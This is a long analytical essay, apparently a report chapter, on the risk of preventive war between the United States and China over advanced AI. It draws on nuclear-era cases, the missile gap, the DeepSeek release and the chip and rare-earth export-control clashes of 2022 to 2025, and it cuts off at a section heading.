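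Allies mattered mainly because the attacker needed them or would expose them to retaliation. Soviet troops could have responded by taking Western Europe, and China could have responded by attacking Taiwan. In 1914, however, Germany's alliance with Austria was a reason to fight, because Germany feared losing Austria if it did not. Because there are only seven cases and the factors tend to occur together, nobody can measure how much each factor mattered.

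Syria's reactor at al Kibar offers something closer to a controlled comparison, because two governments considered attacking the same target. In 2007, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, which was still under construction. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes Bush's view that the Air Force could have destroyed it with "no sweat". Bush declined because he expected a severe backlash if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning. Israel, which Syria threatened much more directly, bombed the reactor that September. Both governments had a high chance of success, so they probably chose differently because Israel feared the reactor more.

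### Statistical studies of preventive attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested such explanations on every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that three things made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policies. All three applied to the United States and China in 1963, ten years after their armies had fought in Korea.

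The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about once in two hundred tries. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it does not show that past conflict causes attacks.

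Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported, in the 2009 version of the paper, that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programs. This finding is harder to reconcile with the history, because LeMay, Robert Johnson and Bush all gave one or both as reasons not to attack. Part of the explanation may be that the study counted serious consideration of an attack along with actual attacks. The factors that lead a leader to ask for a strike plan may differ from those that lead him to decide against using it. Fuhrmann's later survey pays more attention to the harmful consequences of attacking, and he names them as a reason why the United States did not bomb North Korea in 1994.

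That survey also shows how often governments have gone no further than planning. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa's program in the 1970s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials since 1941, but most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. He found only a handful outside such wars. (The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 came after his survey.)

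*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) covers more than nuclear programs. Earlier studies had mostly measured the power states had at the time, although the theory of preventive war is about the power leaders expect them to have later. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and found that the forecasts helped predict who would start wars. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to attack it.

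This is better evidence for the preventive motive than a list of wars, because it shows how the risk of war changes, while a list can show only whether fear was present in the wars that occurred. But a forecast made from data only approximates what leaders believed. In 1963, Kennedy and the State Department expected quite different things from the same Chinese nuclear program. Such forecasts would also be of little use in predicting a shift in power caused by an AI model that nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

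### Allison's Thucydides trap

In the best-known count of conflicts between rising and ruling powers, *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He found that 12 ended in war. He called the danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable. Three of his four peaceful cases, including the Cold War, date from the twentieth century or later.

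Allison's figure of 12 wars in 16 rivalries depends on which cases he included and how he classified them, though people often repeat it as the chance of war. Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan have argued that he made both choices in ways that favor his thesis. Rivalries that faded away are harder to find than those that ended in a great war, because they may not look like serious rivalries. If Allison had overlooked 16 peaceful cases, the share ending in war would fall from 75% to 37.5%.

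Allison's classification of rising and ruling powers is also a problem. He treats the First World War as a rising Germany challenging Britain, but the German generals who pressed for war in 1914 thought their country was losing ground to Russia. He also lists Japan in 1941 as the rising power, though its leaders expected to fall behind too. Both cases may support the idea that shifts in power are dangerous, but they are poor evidence that war tends to follow when a ruling power fears a rising one.

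### What a list of wars leaves out

Studying only the cases that ended in war creates what statisticians call selection bias. Suppose, for example, that leaders have feared a rising rival 100 times and attacked 10 times. Fear then led to war only 10% of the time, but a historian who studies only those 10 wars will find fear in every one and may conclude that it usually leads to war. Suppose also that states without such a fear start wars 1% of the time. Fear then makes war ten times as likely. To calculate either the 10% rate or the tenfold increase, the historian also has to count the cases in which no war began.

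Analogies with AI that draw on 1914, 1941 and Osirak rely on cases selected because a state attacked. An argument for calm that drew only on 1950, 1964 and 1969 would have the same flaw, since those cases are selected for restraint. Lists of wars and near misses also leave out any state that gave up arming because it feared an attack, a case that Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* takes from Debs and Monteiro. Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* also concludes that the better preventive attacks work, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

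Some historians would be wary of calculating a rate at all. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context and resist general lessons, which he admits disappoints policymakers. The reasons officials gave in 1950 and 1964 may be more useful than the count, because one can check whether each would apply to an attack on an AI project.

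Even a low rate of attack is not very reassuring when both countries have nuclear weapons. A 2% annual risk of war between two such countries would add up to about 33% over twenty years. The record is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. If there had been only three occasions on which one nuclear power might have attacked another, and no attacks, that would be statistically compatible with a true attack rate as high as 63%.

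The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues instead that American fears have grown out of proportion to the danger. When it appeared, no one had used nuclear weapons for almost seventy years, and predicted disasters had repeatedly failed to happen. This is a fair warning against the kind of alarm Kennedy felt. But Fuhrmann answers that several cases, above all in South Asia, came close to an attack that could have started a war.

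American officials also took time to decide against attacking. Twenty months passed between Bundy's message to the CIA in January 1963 and the decision of September 1964, and Robert Johnson needed much of that period to show that a Chinese bomb was tolerable and an attack was not worth the risk. Nitze's team thought they had four or five years. A government that believed its rival was weeks from finishing a decisive AI model might have to decide whether to attack before anyone had done a similar analysis.

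## What Washington and Beijing believe about the race, and how they could misjudge it

A government would strike early only if it believed its rival was close to a lasting lead, whether or not the belief was correct. American leaders often talk about a race for such a lead. Chinese leaders rarely do so in public, and analysts disagree about whether this reflects China's plans.

### What American leaders say

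In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission's report contained no evidence for that claim.

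Many officials in the Biden administration had already reached a similar view. In September 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, whereas it had previously aimed to stay only a few generations ahead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first.

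The Trump administration also talks about a race, but many of its officials mean a race for customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Trump himself has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was the world leader in "superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He uses that word for AI in general. Which of these beliefs the president holds matters because lost sales would hardly justify risking a nuclear war.

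Company leaders have made some of the strongest claims about the race, and they often stood to gain from them. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He then founded an investment fund that puts most of its money into energy, chips and data centers. The claims could still be true, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

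The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China gives away its models to make other countries dependent on them, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Many in Washington therefore see China as a formidable rival whose strength comes partly from American models. That view gives little basis for judging how China would do without them.

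### What Chinese leaders and planners say

China's government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its later plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. According to Transformer, the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed economies over decades and gave no country permanent control over other countries.

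In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for it. But the term translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the Politburo may have meant models like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. American analysts could therefore overestimate China's ambition if they read the term as AGI, or underestimate it if they read it as general-purpose software.

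Xi Jinping's speeches fit the plans. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications. In July 2026, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. A leader secretly racing for dominance might say the same things, because they appeal to countries that cannot afford American AI.

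Chinese company leaders are more open about AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. If his view prevailed in the government, China would put more money into robots and less into giant training runs.

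Chinese writers also read American assessments with suspicion. In August 2026, the review commission argued that China's factory and business data could give it an edge in AI, especially in robots. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, called the argument hype and the commission hawkish. It also quoted Denis Simon, a scholar of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. Chinese officials may therefore discount sincere American fears as propaganda.

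### What budgets and chip purchases show

A government convinced that the first AGI would decide which country dominates the century would probably buy every chip it could and put most of them into one project. Neither Washington nor Beijing has done this in public. The United States has not created the program the commission asked for. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, applies AI to scientific research. American companies do most of the spending on AGI, and Washington has at times let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which helps Chinese companies compete with them. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to race.

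China's government has sometimes rejected American chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is a year or two away. It makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and wants Chinese chipmakers to get the orders.

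Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize compute. CSIS disagrees, pointing to a national network that has linked data centers across China since 2022. But the network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second), while CSIS projected that five American companies would have about 8,840 by the end of 2024. A network of that size could help ordinary businesses but would be a poor basis for a race to superintelligence.

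In its 2026 report, the review commission said that China's army was actively seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). An army can use such chips to pick targets, fly drones or sort intelligence, so its efforts to get them are good evidence that China wants military AI but weak evidence that it wants superintelligence.

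### Whether China is racing, hiding or able to turn quickly

The most direct argument that China is not racing comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, in his essay *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China has shown neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) makes much the same argument as his testimony to Congress.

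These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues rely on both the article and the paper. Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, appears to have reached his view independently.

CSIS expects China to hide its efforts. A large data center might sit in an aluminum smelter or beside a hydroelectric dam, where its power use would not stand out, and Americans might learn of a major advance one or two years late. CSIS also suggests that the modest target for the national computing network may be a feint. CSIS is projecting what a clever Chinese planner would do, and it gives no example of a hidden cluster. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a large target could be taken as evidence of racing and a small one as evidence of hiding. Chinese companies usually publish their best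 models soon after finishing them, which is evidence against concealment, though a state laboratory would not have to do the same.

A quick shift by China toward racing is more plausible. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that China would have a clear path to being competitive once its ruling party "wakes up to AGI". Beijing could take over chips that Chinese companies already own, and it has begun to treat AI researchers as a national asset. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing now, but they say that American talk of a race could push it into one.

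The evidence available in late 2026 suggests that China's government is not racing to build superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence of what China would do after a shock, such as an American announcement that AI had begun to improve itself. More useful signs that China had started racing would be an order for companies to hand over chips, or a sudden end to publishing by its best laboratories.

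### Whether China is a peaking power

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, American scholars of international politics, argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China is dangerous because its rise is ending. They think the most aggressive states are often peaking powers, which have grown quickly, raised their ambitions, and then run into slower growth and hostile neighbors. In their view, such a state has to act before it loses the chance to achieve those ambitions. They say China has an aging population, heavy debts and a growing number of countries working against it, so the risk of war over Taiwan is greatest in the 2020s.

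Beckley tested the idea in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), a study of great powers over the past 150 years whose fast growth gave way to a long slowdown. He found that they tended to crack down at home and expand abroad. One of his cases is the United States, which took overseas colonies in the 1890s after a long boom ended. But expansion abroad includes much more than attacking another great power, so the study supports a prediction of more assertive behavior better than one of war.

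Critics dispute both that China's power is peaking and that its leaders believe it is. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued in 2022 that China had not yet reached its peak and could wait, since slower growth would still pay for a stronger military. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders do not think their country is peaking. Xi said in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. That statement is some evidence for Medeiros's view, but few leaders would tell their own party that the country had begun to decline.

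Brands and Beckley's historical examples, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, are also a problem for their argument. Germany's economy was still growing strongly in 1914, and both countries feared a rival's buildup. A state can therefore believe it is running out of time to act because a rival is growing stronger faster, even if its own growth has not slowed.

This makes AI relevant whether or not China's economy is peaking. Chinese leaders could be confident about trade, ships and missiles and still fear a fast American advance in AI. So far they have not acted as if they were in a hurry. By late November 2026, Xi had met Trump three times that year and China had not attacked Taiwan, though Brands and Beckley could fairly answer that the decade is not over.

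### Misjudging the rival's capability

A government can estimate how good its rival's AI is by counting chips, testing models or stealing secrets, but each method can mislead it.

Chips are the easiest input to count, but better software can make up for having fewer of them. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as CNAS estimates, a laboratory whose methods are sixteen months ahead can do as much as a rival with four times its chips. Two analysts who agree on the number of chips in China but differ by sixteen months on how advanced Chinese methods are could therefore reach fourfold different estimates of what Chinese researchers can do with them.

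Tests stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. Two models that score 97% and 98% look equal, though one may be far better at work the test does not cover. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often off target. Outsiders also can't use tests to judge models that companies are still keeping in-house, where AI that speeds up research would be most valuable. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, warns that American companies are moving toward closed development. Other governments, including allies, would then be less able to tell how close anyone was to AGI.

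Spying can help a country assess its rival, but the rival can plant false information. A country may also misjudge its own position if it does not know that a rival has broken into its systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that this could lead both sides to enter a confrontation expecting to win.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviets had tested the first one in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American intelligence agencies could not see most of the Soviet Union, so they estimated how many missiles its factories could build.

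| Date of US estimate | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

The change in 1961 came mostly from photographs. In August 1960, an American Corona satellite returned a capsule of film that covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Further missions showed few launch sites for long-range missiles. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four to six launch pads at the time, while the United States had several dozen missiles ready.

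The estimate of 500 was what the Soviet Union could achieve with an all-out effort, but many people took it as a forecast. The first Soviet missile was so large and awkward that Moscow built very few and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev hid this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Some Americans also had reasons to believe him. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but did not want to reveal what his spy planes had photographed.

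Better information did not end the danger. In October 1961, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and he now faced a real gap. He sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close that gap cheaply. Washington, despite its lead, went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

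The CSIS forecast of hidden Chinese data centers resembles the early missile estimates because it starts from what China could do. Satellites can help, as they did in 1961, because a large data center needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. But analysts could learn most of what they wanted to know about missiles from photographs of launch pads, while photographs of a data center cannot show what its chips are doing. If Washington or Beijing mistakenly came to believe in an AI gap, discovering the error might take much longer than it did with missiles.

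### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

Much of the shock came from a figure of $5.6 million, which many people took to be the whole cost of catching up. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier as the cost of the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was also based on an assumed hourly rent for the chips, not their purchase price. SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent well over $1 billion on servers.

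American opinion about the size of the lead changed much faster than Chinese capability did. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put the lead at two or three years. In June 2025, Sacks put it at three to six months. Epoch AI's average of seven months suggests that Schmidt's estimate was much too high and Sacks's somewhat low.

People also drew opposite lessons from the release. Some concluded that export controls had failed. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's AI rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted stricter controls. He argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly what one would expect from the usual improvement in software. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money,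 which supports Amodei's case for stricter controls.

Later evidence mostly supports the less alarming view. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing center found that DeepSeek's newer models trailed the best American ones in performance, cost and security. Triolo reports that in May 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called DeepSeek overhyped but thought it might become a closer competitor if it had far more compute. The House Homeland Security Committee's finding about extracted capabilities also supports this view, though DeepSeek's published methods included real improvements that American researchers studied and used.

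No government came close to using force over DeepSeek. But Washington misjudged the company even though it had published its models and explained how it made them. Washington would have much less information to correct its first impression of a secret project.

### Misjudging the rival's intentions

In May 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He started a program called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, to watch for signs of a surprise strike. Soviet spies in Western capitals had to report signs such as how many lights were on at night in defense ministries and whether officials were moving their families. Moscow also asked the KGB's London office to track the price paid to blood donors, not knowing that British donors were unpaid.

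Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, which alarmed Moscow further. A secret American review from 1990 described another part of the effort, a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders thought they would be safe at 60%. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45%.

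A made-up example shows why such a watch list can mislead even honest observers. Suppose the chance that a rival is preparing an attack in a given year is one in a thousand. The warning signs appear 90% of the time if it is preparing one, and 5% of the time if it is not, because people work late for many reasons. When the signs appear, the chance that the rival is preparing an attack is only about 1.8%. An official who forgets how rare attacks are may think it is 90%.

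NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 in November 1983, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and just before new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Officers practiced the steps from a conventional war to the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise was annual, but this one included new message formats and periods of radio silence. In response, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert.

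How close this came to war is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. But the 1990 review, made public in 2015, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" and that Perroots had acted correctly out of instinct. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew the exercise well from earlier years and that RYAN was still being set up. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign in Politburo meeting records that members had feared an attack that month.

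There is strong evidence of a general Soviet fear of surprise attack and that some forces took precautions, but little evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first in November 1983. Some important military records remain closed, however. Perroots had to decide while the exercise was under way, without the records that historians now use.

AI makes intentions harder to read because ordinary business produces most of the likely warning signs. A KGB-style watch list for a secret AGI project might include huge chip orders, new power plants and scientists who stop publishing, but all of these also appear when companies compete for customers. The same model can be used to find new medicines or weaknesses in foreign computer networks. Americans may also expect China's government to want what American companies want, much as Moscow wrongly assumed that British hospitals paid for blood.

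Loose language adds to the risk of misjudgment. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Taken literally, the term might lead a Chinese analyst to think Trump was claiming to have superintelligence already, or an American to take Xi's agreement as proof that China was now pursuing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks under that name would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

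### Misjudging how long a lead would last

The United States overestimated how long it would be the only country with atomic bombs. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. In July 1949, the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date of the first Soviet test, but the test took place the next month. Soviet spies had stolen the design, and American officials had also underestimated Soviet scientists.

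A lead in AI could be shorter still, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Even without theft, software improvements would help a rival catch up. Suppose China had one-sixteenth of America's compute and could never add another chip. If it could use every new method, and the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, China would reach today's American level in 32 months. The delay would be shorter if China got more chips and longer if the best methods stayed secret.

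But this calculation concerns a fixed level of AI, and the leader would keep advancing. If AI began to speed up its own development, 32 months might be long enough to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has seen this happen, so past gaps cannot show whether it would be. Fearon, whose bargaining model appears earlier, doubts that even superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure a nuclear power might take. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and warn that even groundless fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

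The two governments could also make opposite errors at once. Suppose that American leaders think their lead will last only six months, while Chinese leaders think it will become permanent. The Americans would hurry to use the lead before it vanished. Chinese leaders would see the hurry as a bid for permanent control and have more reason to sabotage it. (Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that racing through such a period of uncertainty could be safer than lingering in it, a proposal that a later section examines.)

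### Misjudging what the rival would treat as intolerable

In early October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai warned through India's ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington thought he was bluffing. American troops crossed, and by the end of the month Chinese soldiers were fighting them. In 1962, Khrushchev wrongly expected Kennedy to put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba. American intelligence also misjudged Khrushchev, concluding that September that he would not send the missiles, partly because doing so would be too risky.

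Zhou's warning at least named an act that everyone could see, whereas a training run crosses no border, and neither government has publicly said what advance in AI it would refuse to accept. Triolo thinks that neither would let the other reach AGI first without some response, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. But he suspects that Chinese officials have not fully considered what such a race would mean. If so, Beijing may not yet know what advance it would refuse to accept, and American intelligence could not find out.

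Even a clear statement might not settle the question. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable, yet his successor tolerated it. Chinese officials might conclude from that case that Americans exaggerate their limits, or from the Cuban missile crisis that they mean what they say.

The two governments describe the chip controls in different terms. Sullivan called them "a small yard" with "a high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. American officials might therefore see a new control as a minor adjustment, while Chinese leaders see it as another step toward crippling their economy. The Straits Times describes the direct channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up as a way to report serious AI incidents. A new export rule would probably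 not count as such an incident.

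## How a dispute over chips could escalate

Between October 2022 and December 2026, the United States and China repeatedly answered each other's trade restrictions with wider ones, but neither used force over chips. A later round could go further if one government took a step that it considered modest but the other found intolerable.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. Because such lines exist only in people's minds, the two sides can disagree about whether an act was escalation. In 1995, NATO fired cruise missiles at an air-defense site in Bosnia simply because the missiles suited the target, but Serb leaders took the new weapon as a sign that NATO had stepped up the war.

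The missile strike was an example of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. Escalation is deliberate when a government knows it is crossing a line and thinks the gain is worth it. In 1917, Germany ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, knowing this might bring the United States into the war. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. The Berlin raid helped lead to the German bombing campaign against British cities.

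Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot stop a government from crossing a line it does not know about. To avoid that, its rival has to explain where the line is, which may mean admitting a weakness. Preventing accidents depends on how well each government controls its own forces and machines.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorization. This is a good reason to doubt that a chip rule or a hacking incident could start a war by itself. But leaders can authorize a war in response to someone else's misjudgment. China's leaders chose to enter the Korean War in 1950 because of an American advance that was an inadvertent escalation.

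### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The second state then protects itself, and the first sees this as a new threat. Two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race.

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) explains the race by how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A warship is plainly a weapon, but the same data center can train a chatbot or a targeting system. A government that restricts chips to slow a rival's army therefore also slows the rival's businesses and hospitals, and the rival may conclude that its whole economy is the target.

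Each side can find evidence for its view. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026, although the university was on an American blacklist.

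In the textbook security dilemma, a state that enlarges its army makes its neighbor less safe as a side effect. Export controls differ because they work only by leaving the rival weaker than it would have been. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, accordingly describes the American policy as a shift from defense to offense. American officials can answer that the controls defend the United States against what China's army might do with the chips.

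China's response fits the textbook account of escalation better. Beijing supports its own chipmakers partly to protect itself from a cutoff of foreign supplies, and Americans then see those companies' progress as a reason for tighter controls.

### From chips to minerals, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials wanted to cut off the supply of chips that supported China's military modernization, surveillance and broader economy. The restrictions covered American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world and, according to The Cairo Review, drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Beijing saw the policy as an attempt to contain China.

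China announced its first controls on chip materials nine months later, in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its own limits on chipmaking machines. Exporters would need licenses to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. The licensing system let Beijing show Washington what it could cut off without yet doing so.

Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024 to more chipmaking tools and a large number of Chinese companies. China then banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the ban as widely seen as retaliation. American industry could not easily replace some of these materials. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and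 36% of its mined antimony, according to figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But the ban covered only the United States, so China could still sell the same materials to America's allies.

### The clash and truce of 2025

President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, and China responded in part with controls on seven rare earth elements, metals used in the magnets of cars and missiles. That month Washington also halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the earlier limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that Washington let sales resume three months later. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without them.

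The most dangerous exchange so far began on September 29, 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. American officials wanted to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. By one estimate, in The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls*, the change raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,400 to 20,000. It came less than two weeks after a tentative deal over the app TikTok, a deal the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, calls a rare glimpse of de-escalation. If American officials thought they were only closing a loophole, the escalation was inadvertent.

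On October 9, China announced controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. A ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the new American rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Foreign companies would need Chinese licenses even for some sales between two other countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that this requirement closely resembled American practice, and that China had added its own version of the 50% ownership rule. Beijing may therefore have thought it was matching the American measures.

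The next day, Trump accused Beijing of suddenly raising tensions and announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software, to start by November 1, according to TribLive. "The Chinese miscalculated," the China specialist Yun Sun said in The New York Times' *With Tariff Threat and Trade Controls, China and U.S. Renew Game*. She said China's rules shocked people around the world, who thought China had overreacted.

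Trump and Xi ended the exchange at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended its October 9 controls, according to official statements quoted by the law firm Pillsbury. China later also suspended its minerals ban. Both leaders had good reason to settle, because American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths and China needed American customers. Trump's tariff and many of the Chinese controls had also not yet taken effect, so the leaders could shelve them without giving up much.

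The truce did not remove the causes of the clash, and Beijing may have learned from it that economic retaliation works. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down. If Beijing expects retaliation to succeed, it is likely to use it sooner next time.

### Chip sales and the rule of November 2026

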